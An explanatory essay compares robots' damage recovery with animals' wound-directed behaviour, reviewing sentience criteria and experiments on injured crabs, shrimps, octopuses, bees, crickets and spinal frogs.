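# Robots that recover from damage, compared with animals that tend their wounds

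## Why tending a wound counts as evidence of feeling

Wound-directed behaviour is behaviour that an animal aims at an injured part of its own body, as when a dog licks a cut paw or a person cradles a sprained wrist. Biologists who study pain count it among the signs that an animal can feel. Some robots do something that looks related, called damage recovery, in which a machine that has lost a leg or a motor regains the ability to walk or reach. Some of them use a self-model, a representation of their own body that lets them predict the results of their movements. When the predictions are wrong, the robot revises the model and searches for a new gait, a repeating pattern of leg movements.

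The dog and the robot both respond to a change in their own bodies. Whether this similarity is any evidence of feeling in the robot depends on why researchers accepted wound-directed behaviour as evidence in animals. They took about thirty years and several revisions to settle on their reasons, to the extent that they have.

### Detecting harm and feeling it

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) note in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* that a sentient being may be unable to reflect on its feelings or to understand anyone else's. (Decapods are crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives.) Nociception is detecting and responding to noxious stimuli, which are those that damage the body or threaten to, and it can happen without any feeling. Many animals do it with nociceptors, sensory cells that respond only to extreme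 stimuli, such as great heat or crushing pressure.

Pain is an unpleasant felt experience linked to actual or possible injury. The International Association for the Study of Pain's 1994 definition, quoted in *Painful dilemmas*, describes it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) separates a sensory aspect of pain, in which a person perceives an injury, from an affective aspect, in which the experience feels bad. Doctors give morphine to control the bad feeling, which is also the main source of ethical concern.

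Touching a hot stove is the standard illustration of the difference between nociception and pain. A person who does so pulls the hand away by reflex, and the pain comes after the hand has begun to move, so it cannot have caused the movement. An observer who saw only the arm jerk back would have no good reason to infer pain, because the reflex would have happened without it. Over the next hour, the person may hold the hand, run it under the tap and keep it off the steering wheel on the drive home. These acts come after the pain has set in, and people who do them will usually explain that the hand hurts. The case for treating wound-tending as evidence of feeling begins with this difference, though a late response can in principle be as mechanical as an early one.

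Lawmakers have also relied on the distinction between reflex and pain. British law has protected vertebrates in laboratories since 1986 but excluded almost all invertebrates. *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans* attributes this exclusion to the view that invertebrates' protective reactions are only nociceptive reflexes, which are automatic responses to harmful stimuli and don't require pain.

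### Tending, guarding, compensation and repair

An injured body can do several things about its injury, and everyday words for them run together.

Tending is touching, rubbing, grooming or licking the injured part. A child who rubs a banged elbow is tending it. Guarding is shielding the injured part or sparing it from use, as someone with a cracked rib does by sleeping on the other side. Compensation is moving differently to get a task done despite the injury, like a dog that learns to run on three legs after losing one. Repair is restoring the damaged part itself, as skin does when it closes over a graze.

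Of the responses to injury, only tending and guarding are directed at the wound. A three-legged dog's gait compensates for a leg that is gone, and the dog may run that way long after the stump has stopped hurting. A graze heals whether the animal is awake, asleep or under anaesthetic. So neither compensation nor repair, however impressive, suggests feeling in the way that rubbing a hurt elbow does.

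Limping is hard to interpret because it can both protect an injury and keep the animal moving, as when a man with a blistered heel walks on the ball of his foot. If he still keeps the heel off the floor when he sits down, he is guarding it. A painkiller can also help tell them apart, since it should undo a limp that spares a sore joint but not one caused by a missing leg. Vets already use plates that measure the force under each limb to judge both the severity of arthritis and the effect of a painkiller.

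Vets also assess these behaviours separately. The National Academies' *Recognition and Assessment of Pain*, American guidance on laboratory animals, defines guarding as a change of posture that prevents movement of, or contact with, a body part. It lists licking, scratching or rubbing a painful area as a separate sign. In *Robenacoxib versus meloxicam for the management of pain and inflammation*, a trial of two painkillers in dogs after surgery, clinicians scored a dog's attention to its wound from 0 for ignoring it to 4 for chewing it, with looking, licking and rubbing in between. They scored lameness and stiffness separately, once the dog was out of its kennel.

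These vets all accept that dogs feel pain. They use the behaviour to judge how much a particular dog is suffering, and even for that purpose the National Academies warn that the usual signs can have causes other than pain. Anyone who cites a crab rubbing its claw as evidence of feeling needs the same behaviour to support a larger conclusion, because whether crabs feel anything at all is still an open question.

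### How the criterion took shape

The influential early list of criteria for animal pain appeared in *Lives in the balance* (1991), which is known in the field as Smith and Boyd, after its editors, and was produced by an Institute of Medical Ethics working party. Five of its seven criteria concern the nervous system and drugs: receptors for noxious stimuli, higher brain centres, pathways between the two, receptors for opioids, and painkillers that alter the animal's responses. The other two concern behaviour. The animal's response to something that would hurt a human must show "functional similarity" to the human response, meaning that the animal acts to avoid or limit damage to its body. The response must also persist, with the animal unwilling to undergo the procedure again and able to learn what preceded it. A European expert panel applied these criteria in 2005, in a report that shaped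 the European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals.

The phrase "functional similarity" causes few problems when applied to mammals. *A Question of Pain in Invertebrates* (Smith, 1991) bases the assumption that all mammals feel something like pain on the basic physiology they share with humans, so a similar response only confirms what the anatomy already suggests. A crab's anatomy doesn't provide the same support, and the phrase is far too broad to be used without it. It would cover jerking a limb off a hot surface, because this limits damage to the body and humans do it too.

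*Defining and Assessing Animal Pain* (Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues, 2014) sets two conditions for animal pain, intended to be clear enough for people with a legal or ethical duty to limit it. Noxious events must affect an animal's nerves, physiology and behaviour differently from harmless ones, and they must change what the animal is motivated to do afterwards, so that it will, for example, accept some disadvantage to reach a painkiller. *Pain in aquatic animals* (Sneddon, 2015) gives more detailed criteria, which include behaviours such as "wound guarding, limping, rubbing, licking or excessive grooming". The responses must go beyond a withdrawal reflex, painkillers must reduce them, and an animal must meet all the criteria.

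Sneddon also reports an argument for why feeling should show itself in protective behaviour. If injury were not unpleasant, animals would go on damaging themselves, leading to disease, lost limbs and death. An animal certainly needs some strong and lasting signal that changes what it does after an injury, but the argument assumes that this signal has to feel like something, which is the point in dispute.

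Birch and colleagues then rewrote the list for a British government assessment of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The same five researchers published the framework in a journal the next year, as Crump and colleagues. They thought some of the earlier criteria were too narrow. Smith and Boyd looked for opioids, but an invertebrate might well dampen its responses to harm with some other chemical. They thought other criteria were too easy to meet. The hot-stove reflex passes the test of functional similarity, and it would also pass as "movement away from noxious stimuli", an item on Sneddon's list. Persistent unwillingness may be only sensitisation, a heightened reaction to something met before, which occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

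The third complaint, from Crump and colleagues, was that Sneddon's group double counted by treating an animal's dosing itself with a painkiller and its accepting a drawback to get one as separate evidence. The same problem applies to wounds. Sneddon's 2015 checklist lists protective behaviour separately from rubbing, limping or guarding, so an animal that guards a wound can count as meeting both criteria.

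Birch and colleagues instead wanted behaviour that needs centralised, integrative processing, in which a nervous system brings together information from many sources. Their reason is that researchers who study consciousness in humans and other mammals widely agree that feeling depends on brain regions that integrate information, though they disagree about which regions matter. An invertebrate need not have the same regions, any more than a crab needs a mammal's eye to see, but it does need to do something that a reflex alone could not.

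### The eight criteria

The framework of 2021 and 2022 has eight criteria. The first four concern the nervous system and drugs, the rest behaviour.

1. **Nociception:** the animal has nociceptors.
2. **Sensory integration:** it has brain regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception:** nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Analgesia:** drugs, or the animal's own signalling chemicals, change its response to harm as they would if they eased a bad feeling.
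5. **Motivational trade-offs:** it weighs harm against reward, flexibly and on a common scale of value.
6. **Flexible self-protection:** it protects an injured place in ways that go beyond reflex.
7. **Associative learning:** it learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. **Analgesia preference:** when injured, it seeks out a painkiller or puts getting one ahead of other needs.

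The sixth criterion concerns wounds. The animal must show "flexible self-protective behaviour", such as wound-tending, guarding, grooming or rubbing, and the behaviour must be "of a type likely to involve representing the bodily location of a noxious stimulus". Limping, which was on Sneddon's list, is no longer among the examples, and compensation and repair do not appear at all.

Crump and colleagues call behaviour "flexible" if one kind of harm can lead the animal to do different things in different circumstances, whereas a reflex runs the same way each time. The animal may also notice when a response fails and try another, and individuals of one species may differ in what they do and in what order. Crump and colleagues do not require the animal to plan ahead or reflect.

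Flexibility alone would be too weak a test, since a sea anemone's reflexes can switch off when another anemone is near. Schnell, Browning and colleagues therefore explain in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that the animal should also target its response to where on its body the harm occurred, which indicates that it represents the place internally. After a minor arm injury, squid become more reactive to both touch and sight, and their nerves show heightened activity even on the side of the body away from the wound. But they do not attend to the wound itself, although they handle other spots close to it. Schnell and colleagues read this as a general state of vigilance and have low confidence that squid meet the criterion.

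A response can also occur in the right place without being directed there. In an online discussion of the criterion, a researcher named Guillaume described worms that contract only in the part of the body that an ultraviolet laser strikes. He thought local nerves might produce the contraction without any central process. This distinction matters when judging either an animal or a machine. A sprained ankle swells without anything having to locate it, whereas a person has to locate the ankle to rub it. The experiments with injured crabs, shrimps, bees and octopuses are largely attempts to find behavior that, like rubbing, is directed at the wound.

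Even a clear success would show only that an animal knows where it is injured. That knowledge is part of the sensory side of pain, but pain matters because it feels bad. In humans, sensing an injury and feeling bad usually occur together, and a nervous system that can combine a bodily location with everything else going on is probably the sort that has feelings. A success would therefore make sentience more probable, though Crump and colleagues concede that any pattern of behaviour and brain activity could conceivably occur without it.

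### From criteria to a verdict

For this reason, the framework treats no single criterion as conclusive. Confidence that a group of animals meets each criterion is graded from none to very high, and only criteria rated high or very high count. Seven or eight make "very strong evidence" of sentience, five or six "strong evidence", three or four "substantial evidence" and two "some evidence". With fewer than two, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown the other signs to be absent. The framework drops Sneddon's rule that an animal must meet every criterion, because that rule would penalise little-studied species.

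The number of criteria an animal meets is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. Crump and colleagues say the criteria are unequal, but do not give them numerical weights, which they think would be arbitrary. They consider seeking out painkillers compelling evidence on its own, and merely having nociceptors very little. Flexible self-protection can still change an animal's grade. True crabs met five criteria, which is strong evidence, and would drop a grade without it. Hermit crabs and their relatives met three, including flexible self-protection. Assessments also change over time. In 2021 octopuses met seven criteria and squid four; in the published update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), octopuses meet six and squid five. The update still calls the evidence for squid "substantial", although five criteria would have made it "strong" under the 2021 bands.

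Birch and colleagues wrote for legislators, who have to act before anyone is certain. They recommended that British animal welfare law treat all decapods and all cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) as sentient, including the many species that no one has tested, just as the law already generalises from laboratory rats to other mammals. The government extended its bill to cover both groups, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises them. Cooper, Tinarwo and Ventura (2022), in *Decapods as food, companions and research animals*, see consequences for how the fishing and farming industries slaughter these animals, and a greater duty of care for their keepers.

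## What injured crabs, shrimps, bees and octopuses do

The British act covers all of the roughly 15,000 decapod species, but the evidence in the review by Crump and colleagues that decapods tend or guard an injury comes from six species.

A convincing experiment harms one part of an animal's body and counts how often the animal attends to that part. It compares this count with the counts for an uninjured part and for a harmless touch in the same place. Without these comparisons, researchers can't tell whether an animal that rubs its antenna is tending an injury, is restless, or is cleaning off whatever touched it. Few experiments on crustaceans make both comparisons, and researchers noticed some of the most striking behaviour but did not count it.

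### Crabs

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether crustaceans respond to chemical irritants. Elwood, Dalton and Riddell (2017), in *Aversive responses by shore crabs to acetic acid but not to capsaicin*, tested two irritants common in studies of pain in vertebrates: acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and capsaicin, which makes chillies hot. Crabs with acid on their mouths moved their mouthparts, scratched at their mouths with their claws and tried to escape, all significantly more than controls did. Crabs with acid on one eye did the same and also kept that eye withdrawn for longer than the other. Capsaicin had no more effect than mineral oil or water.

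Shore crabs may scratch their mouths after getting acid in an eye. Crump and colleagues think the scratching is directed at a place the acid harmed, because a groove runs from the eye socket to the mouth and the acid probably reached both. They would prefer an experiment with a stimulus that affects only one of them. For now, the response that most clearly matches the site of harm is withdrawing the eye, but shore crabs also do this by reflex when they feel a puff of air. The scratching looks less like a reflex, and the crabs kept responding after the researchers had stopped applying the acid. Elwood and colleagues consider this consistent with pain, though they say nobody can prove pain in any animal.

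Crabs can shed a damaged limb, which biologists call autotomy. McCambridge and colleagues (2016) pulled a claw off some edible crabs by hand and induced others to shed one. The crabs whose claw was pulled off were significantly more likely to touch the wound with their remaining claw or front walking legs. Both groups were missing a claw, so its absence cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that tearing a claw off leaves a worse wound than shedding it.

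McCambridge's group also saw some declawed crabs shudder when they touched the wound and others shield it with the remaining claw, but did not count how often either happened. Crump and colleagues accept these as credible reports from qualified observers, but without counts nobody can say whether shielding was common, or whether crabs that had shed their claws did it too.

The most detailed numbers come from experiments with formalin, a formaldehyde solution that researchers have long injected into the paws of laboratory animals to study inflammatory pain. In 2012, a group in Vladivostok adapted the method to Asian shore crabs. They injected one claw of each crab with either formalin or seawater and filmed the crabs. Both groups froze briefly. The formalin crabs then rubbed the injected claw against their other limbs about 20 times in a minute on average, compared with about once for the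 seawater crabs. A fifth of the formalin crabs shed the claw, typically about half a minute after the injection, while none of the seawater crabs did.

The group also counted how often the tip of each claw touched the floor as the crabs walked. Crabs injected with seawater in one claw used both claws equally. Three minutes after the injection, the formalin crabs made only about 20% of their claw contacts with the injured claw. This rose to about 40% over the next five minutes, and after ten minutes the difference had gone. The crabs were guarding a claw that still worked. Vets measure something similar with plates that record how much weight a dog puts on a sore leg.

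Between walks, most of the formalin crabs also seemed to hold the injured claw closer to the shell than the healthy one, but the researchers did not measure this. Kotsyuba and colleagues (2010) had injected formalin into the same species and described the crabs' behaviour without counting it. They reported that control crabs also pressed the injected claw to the shell for the first few seconds, so the posture may at first be a response to the needle. Later, the formalin crabs repeatedly bent, straightened and shook the injured claw.

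These crabs rubbed their injured claw, shook it and kept it off the floor, and a few got rid of it. This variety is good evidence of flexible self-protection. A single reflex would not produce it, though several reflexes might.

### Shrimps and prawns

Barr and colleagues (2008) applied acetic acid, sodium hydroxide (a strong alkali) or gentle force to one antenna of a small prawn, *Palaemon elegans*. The prawns groomed and rubbed the treated antenna. They groomed less if the researchers had first applied benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, as one would expect if the grooming were a response to harm.

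However, benzocaine alone also made the prawns groom. This is odd, because an anaesthetic should quieten the nerves that signal damage, and Barr's group had taken grooming as a sign of damage. Benzocaine may irritate an antenna before numbing it, or prawns may groom an antenna whenever there is something on it, including acid.

Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, lean towards cleaning as the explanation for the prawns' grooming. They repeated the experiment on Louisiana red swamp crayfish, white shrimp and grass shrimp, with 17 to 24 animals in each test. Half the animals got acid or alkali on one antenna, and half got only water or seawater. In preliminary trials, crayfish and white shrimp ignored concentrations like those in the prawn study, so Puri and Faulkes used much stronger solutions for them. They filmed each animal for ten minutes,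 twice as long as Barr's group had, and saw essentially no grooming in any species. Benzocaine, which they tried only on crayfish, had no effect. In one test, grass shrimp moved about less after the alkali, but the effect did not appear in two repeats.

Barr's group and Puri and Faulkes may have got different results because species differ in how readily they groom. Crump and colleagues suggest that the choice of acid may explain the difference, since Puri and Faulkes used hydrochloric acid instead of acetic acid. That seems less likely, because both groups also used sodium hydroxide, which had produced the largest effects in the prawns. Barr's group also counted the times when an antenna touched the tank wall, which Puri and Faulkes left out because a long antenna in a small tank will often touch the wall by accident.

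Puri and Faulkes also recorded from the nerves in crayfish antennae and found none that reliably responded to acid, alkali or benzocaine, although the same nerves still responded to touch. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, an animal without nociceptors would presumably be insensitive to damage, but Puri and Faulkes did not conclude that crustaceans lack them. In *Can crayfish take the heat?* (2015), they found that crayfish respond quickly and strongly to high temperatures, as do nerve cells in their antennae, but not to cold, capsaicin or isothiocyanate, the chemical that makes wasabi hot. Crump and colleagues point out that Puri and Faulkes did not try moderate heat, so the cells may be detecting temperature rather than damage. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* has since described possible nociceptive responses in shore crabs. The failed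 replication may therefore be better evidence of how crayfish respond to acid, which they rarely meet, than of whether they protect an injury.

Diarte-Plata and colleagues (2012) cut an eyestalk off freshwater prawns (*Macrobrachium americanum*). A large majority rubbed the wound if the researchers left it uncovered, but only a few did if the researchers had covered it to stop the bleeding. Both groups had lost an eye, so the rubbing depended on the state of the wound and not on the missing part, as with the declawed crabs.

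### Hermit crabs, and the ratings for each group

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell, which protects its soft abdomen. Robert Elwood's group gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells to find out when they would leave. In each of two studies, the researchers saw one crab groom its abdomen after a shock. In a third, *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event* (Appel and Elwood, 2009), they shocked the crabs in a different way, and 31 of the 61 that left their shells groomed the abdomen. Appel and Elwood think the new method delivered the shock more effectively. The crabs also showed signs of remembering the shock at least a day later.

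Shocks are a poor way to find out whether an animal knows where it is hurt. Puri and Faulkes note that a shock can excite any electrically excitable cell, including muscle, so the animal may be responding to something other than damage. These studies also applied shocks only inside the shell, where the abdomen is, and never elsewhere to see whether the animals would groom there instead.

Crump and colleagues rated how confident they were that each group of decapods shows flexible self-protection. The table lists their ratings and the relevant observations.

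| Group | Confidence | Counted | Reported without counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crabs | Very high | Rubbing and sparing a claw after formalin; touching the wound after declawing; scratching the mouth after acid | Shielding the wound; shuddering; pressing or shaking the injured claw |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | High | 31 of 61 groomed the abdomen after a shock | One crab grooming in each of two studies |
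| Caridean shrimps, including prawns and grass shrimp | Medium | Grooming an antenna in one species, but not in another; rubbing a cut eyestalk | None |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | Low | No grooming in crayfish after acid or alkali | None |
| Penaeid shrimps, including white shrimp | Low | No grooming after acid or alkali | None |
| Spiny lobsters | Low | None | None |

A low rating means there is little evidence either way, not that lobsters probably ignore their wounds. Crump and colleagues define the highest rating, very high confidence, as leaving no room for reasonable doubt. They concede that none of the crab studies would be fully convincing alone, and rely on the agreement among them. They count five studies, though their discussion of the criterion describes four. The agreement strengthens the evidence because the species and injuries differed, and the crabs attended to the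 injured place each time.

The rating for hermit crabs looks generous. It depends on one count and two anecdotes, while caridean shrimps have a lower rating despite two experiments with counts. The shrimps seem to be rated lower because Puri and Faulkes tried and failed to repeat one of those experiments, whereas Crump and colleagues mention no attempt to repeat the hermit crab result. If hermit crabs had a medium rating here, they would meet only two of the eight criteria, and the evidence that they are sentient would fall from "substantial" to "some".

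### Octopuses

Octopuses also attend to the place where they have been hurt. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier experiments. Crook (2021) found that octopuses groom or scratch a part of the body after contact with acetic acid. Alupay and colleagues (2014) squeezed a spot on an octopus's arm with serrated forceps for up to 20 seconds, and the octopus groomed the area. Forceps leave no chemical behind, so it is unlikely that the octopuses were only washing one off. Cuttlefish also groom or scratch where researchers have applied acid.

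Squid become more reactive after an injury to an arm but leave it alone, so sensitised nerves do not automatically lead to tending, even in close relatives of octopuses.

An animal's body also limits how it can tend an injury. Rats rub their faces after an irritating injection. Trout have no limbs to rub with, so they rub the sore place against the gravel and the sides of the tank. An experimenter who looked only for rubbing with a limb would miss this, and animals with hard shells or short legs may protect their wounds in ways no one has thought to count.

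### Bees and crickets

Entomologists had often stated that insects do not protect injured body parts, but Gibbons and colleagues could find no experiment that had tested this. They took 82 bumblebees from seven colonies and held each one still with a sponge. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a soldering iron at 65°C, touched one antenna of another 28 with the same iron unheated, and left the other 24 alone. Brief contact at 65°C does a bee no lasting harm. For the next 25 minutes, they recorded how long each bee groomed each antenna.

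Over the whole 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna for about 18 seconds and the other for about two, whether the iron had been hot or not. Heat did make a difference in the first two minutes, when bees groomed a heated antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other one for 0.8. With the unheated iron, the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Bees in the untouched group also groomed very little.

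The effect appeared only in the first two minutes of a 25-minute recording. Gibbons and colleagues tested several periods, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the result held after a strict correction for this. They also argue that the timing makes sense. Mice groom for about three minutes after a formalin injection, stop, and start again when inflammation sets in. A burn too mild to leave damage might produce only the early phase.

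The preprint *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* describes a later experiment with a similar result. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* reported that a journal published the study in May 2026. The experiment improved on the bee experiment in two ways. Each of the 80 crickets went through all three conditions (a probe at 65°C, an unheated probe and no contact) in random order, so the researchers could compare each cricket with itself. The people who scored the films also did not know which condition they were watching.

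In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the researchers report that heat more than doubled the chance that a cricket would groom the touched antenna, compared with the control conditions, and that the grooming lasted about four times as long. The crickets concentrated on the heated side, whereas after a gentle touch or no contact they groomed both antennae about equally. Grooming was highest at the start and tapered off over several minutes. Gibbons and colleagues had worried that handling stress might have suppressed some of their bees' grooming. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* provides evidence on this question, because the researchers ran the test in a calmer and a more stressful setting and found no difference between them.

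Taylor's (2025) conference poster, *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets*, reports an experiment on a second cricket species with a probe at 70°C. These crickets also groomed the heated antenna in longer bouts. The effect was stronger in females, a difference the house cricket researchers did not find. Taylor tested each cricket four times, and nearly half of the variation in the number of grooming bouts came from lasting differences between individuals. Crump and colleagues count such differences as a form of flexibility.

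Grooming alone is weak evidence of harm, because many things can cause it. Maliszewska, Jankowska and colleagues (2026), in *TRP channel activation and cholinergic signaling in insect thermoregulation*, tested a drug that blocks certain nerve receptors by putting it on cockroaches' backs. The cockroaches groomed their uninjured antennae for about three times as long as a control group did. The bee and cricket researchers avoided this problem by comparing each animal's two antennae, since a drug or general agitation should affect both.

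These experiments give good evidence that an insect can aim its grooming at the part of its body that was harmed. They give less evidence of flexibility, because the researchers measured only grooming, which bees and crickets already use to clean themselves. Crump and colleagues look for an animal that varies its response as if trying different solutions, as the crabs with formalin in their claws seemed to do. A bee that groomed its burnt antenna, got no relief and then tried something else would be stronger evidence, but nobody has tested for that.

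Insects can also stay sensitive after they stop grooming. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (2026) covers two lasting changes: allodynia, in which an animal reacts to a harmless touch as though it were harmful, and hyperalgesia, in which it overreacts to a harmful one. Researchers had previously studied these states in only one insect, the fruit fly. However, a sensitive ant is not necessarily tending a wound, as the squid show.

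### Insects that seem to ignore their injuries

Some insects appear not to notice severe injuries. Eisemann and colleagues (1984) reviewed such cases, and entomologists have cited the review hundreds of times as evidence that insects do not feel pain. Ants walked normally on a crushed leg, male mantises went on mating while the female ate them, and other insects fed on their own open wounds. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, reports seeing injured cockroaches eat their own internal organs, and says Mormon crickets do so too. They seem to respond to the protein in their guts as they would to any other food, even when they are not hungry.

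It is hard to imagine a mammal doing this, and Adamo concludes that insect pain is unlikely. She accepts that insects' responses to damage are far more complex than reflexes, and that they learn from electric shocks to avoid things. Her main reason is how insect brains are organised. Signals about damage go to two separate regions, and researchers have found little sign of the network that, in humans, combines such signals with emotion and memory before a person feels pain. She allows that the relevant parts of the insect brain are poorly understood.

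Barrett and Fischer, as Rowe reports in *Research Summary*, object that the cases in Eisemann's review are anecdotes and that nobody measured how common the behaviour is. When researchers severely injured black soldier fly larvae, only 0.63% tried to eat at the wound. Wild female mantises eat the male in only a minority of matings, and males approach hungry-looking females with caution. An animal that behaves normally after an injury may still be in pain, since injured people sometimes carry on as normal in an emergency and injured prey animals may hide a limp from predators.

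Barrett and Fischer also list insects that attend to an injury. Crickets may stop feeding and mating to groom a wound, and a mantis stung by a velvet ant (a kind of wasp) will let go of it and groom the sting. Some of their counterexamples are no better documented than Eisemann's cases. Cockroaches reportedly groom a puncture in the abdomen, but Gibbons and colleagues note that nobody measured this or compared it with a control. The same is true of reports that moth caterpillars turn and touch a pinched leg with their mouthparts.

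The experiments on bees and crickets refute the general claim that insects never protect an injured part. They do not settle the case of the ant walking on its crushed leg, because the researchers deliberately used heat that would do no lasting damage. An insect might well groom a burnt antenna and still walk on a broken leg. Barrett and Fischer suggest this could be because insects have external skeletons. A mammal limps to take weight off an injury, but taking weight off an insect's damaged leg may not protect it in the same way. They argue that Eisemann's review gives poor grounds for ruling out pain in insects, but they do not claim that insects feel it.

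### Walking with a leg missing

Many invertebrates keep walking after losing legs. A tarantula that has lost two of its eight legs can keep up its speed by changing the order or timing of its steps. Like a three-legged dog, it compensates by adapting its gait to the remaining legs, which does not involve tending the stumps.

The crabs with formalin in one claw also walked differently, but they still had the claw. Its use fell to a fifth of their claw contacts and returned to half within ten minutes. A change in gait that fades while the limb is still attached is much more likely to be guarding than compensation. (The opposite does not hold, because an animal may guard a badly damaged limb for the rest of its life.)

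An experiment on declawed crabs shows how to separate compensation for a lost limb from attention to the wound. McCambridge's group compared crabs that had lost one claw in different ways. All of them had to manage with one claw, so any compensation should have been much the same. Only their attention to the wound differed, and that is the behaviour that bears on feeling.

Limping in insects is harder to interpret. Rowe mentions evidence that some insects change their gait after an injury, possibly to reduce the load on the damaged part, but researchers have published very little about how injured insects move. A beetle with a cracked leg might limp to keep its weight off the leg, or because the leg no longer bends properly.

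## Aiming at an injury without a brain or without awareness

Wound-directed behaviour raises a doubt like the one about the limping beetle. An animal could aim at its injury because the injury feels bad, or its nerves could direct the movement without any feeling. The more often the behaviour occurs without feeling, the weaker it is as evidence of pain. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an animal can feel pain, then sees it rub a wound. If nine in ten animals that feel pain would do this, and one in ten of those that don't, the chance rises to 90%. If six in ten of the animals that don't feel pain would do it, the chance rises only to 60%.

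Nobody knows the real figures, because nobody can sort animals this way. The closest substitutes are animals in which experimenters have cut the spinal cord or brainstem off from the brain above it, and people who can say they felt nothing.

### The spinal frog

A spinal frog is a frog whose spinal cord an experimenter has cut just behind the head. The cord below the cut is still alive, but it can't exchange signals with the brain. If someone puts a scrap of paper soaked in acid on the frog's back, the frog flicks it away with a hind leg.

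*Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping* (Sergio and Ostry, 1993) describes how a frog's wipe depends on where the irritant is. If the irritant is on the back, the foot comes up and over. If it is on a hind leg, the other hind leg bends and wipes it off with the inside of the ankle. If it is on the belly, the foot brushes along the underside. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) put the irritant on a foreleg and found that the frog still removed it when they changed the foreleg's position relative to the body.

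Nerves in the skin signal which patch is irritated, but the position of a patch on the foreleg depends on how the foreleg is bent, so the spinal cord also has to allow for the angles of those joints. It has to select a type of wipe and then find angles for the hip, knee, ankle and foot that will bring the foot to the right place. Those four joints can move in eight independent ways, but three numbers are enough to specify any point in space, so many postures would work and the cord has to settle on one.

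The spinal cord may have a simple way of doing some of this. Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, filmed frogs wiping their backs. If *y* is how far forward the irritant is, the tip of the foot goes to roughly *a* + *b* × *y*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Each joint angle follows a rule of the same kind with its own constants. A cord that worked like this would only need to bend each joint by an amount that depends on *y*, possibly without regard to the other joints, and would not have to solve any geometry.

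Sergio and Ostry sewed small lights to the legs of bullfrogs and tracked them 400 times a second while the frogs wiped acid paper from eight places on the back. The frogs moved the foot further forward when the paper was further forward, but they did not adjust it from side to side. A bullfrog's foot is long enough to cover half the width of its back, so the paper met a different part of the foot. One frog adjusted mainly its knee and another mainly a joint in its foot, while the other two used several joints.

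Wiping the back therefore requires less of a map of the body than it seems to. Wiping a foreleg that has been moved requires more, because the spinal cord has to combine the foreleg's position with the hind leg's movement. Even this wipe may have simple components. According to *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses*, the frog's spinal cord constructs and corrects its movements by adding together a few basic building blocks.

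Giszter and colleagues found that wipes to the back had essentially the same form in spinal frogs and intact ones, so the wipe alone doesn't show whether a frog has a working brain. The spinal frog represents the location of the harm, as the sixth criterion requires, in at least a minimal sense. Representing the location is therefore weak evidence of awareness by itself, and the criterion depends mainly on its requirement that the behaviour be flexible.

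### Changing legs

The frog's spinal cord is fairly flexible too. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes an experiment that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. Pflüger touched acid to the thigh of a decapitated frog and noted which foot it used to wipe the acid away. He then washed the frog, cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog typically used its other foot, or rubbed the thigh against a nearby surface. In 1871 William Rutherford reported the same result in frogs with the cord cut below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, so no remnant of the brain can explain the behavior.

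The philosopher Rudolf Lotze objected that the frog's nervous system might have learned such movements before the operation. But when experimenters held one leg of a brainless frog straight up from its body and put acid on it, the frog raised its other leg to the same position and wiped, a movement few frogs are likely to have practised.

Other responses grew stronger when the irritation was repeated. *On Reflex Motions*, an early account of decapitated frogs, describes one that drew back its forepaws when the experimenter irritated them, drew them back further the second time, and the third time hid them under its belly and lay down.

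The frog may have used its second leg without noticing that its first attempt had failed. *On Reflex Motions* also reports that how far a reflex spreads through the body depends mainly on the strength of the stimulus and how irritable the animal is. Acid that stays on the skin keeps irritating it, and the growing disturbance in the spinal cord might bring the second leg into action even if nothing had registered the loss of the first. This is a guess about the mechanism, but it matters for other animals, because an observer using the eight criteria would probably have credited Pflüger's frog with flexibility.

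### Dogs, cats and rats

Mammals can also direct movements at their skin without help from the brain. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington found that a dog with a severed spinal cord will scratch its flank with a hind leg when something tickles the skin there. *The Spinal Neurons Exhibit an ON-OFF and OFF-ON Firing Activity* follows Sherrington in describing the movement as stereotyped and relatively simple. Experimenters can paralyse the muscles of a decerebrate cat, whose brainstem no longer has a working connection to the higher parts of the brain, and then set off scratching. The nerves produce the scratching rhythm although the leg doesn't move. The rhythm evidently doesn't need a signal that a foot has reached the itch or that the itch has gone.

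Something like guarding can also occur without awareness. When an animal's leg bends away from a painful stimulus, the opposite leg may straighten to take the weight. *Spinal shock, crossed extensor reflex, and mass reflex in dogs and cats* notes that Sherrington demonstrated this crossed extensor reflex without conscious brain activity. A dog may need only its spinal cord to hold up a hurt paw and stand on the opposite leg, at least for a moment.

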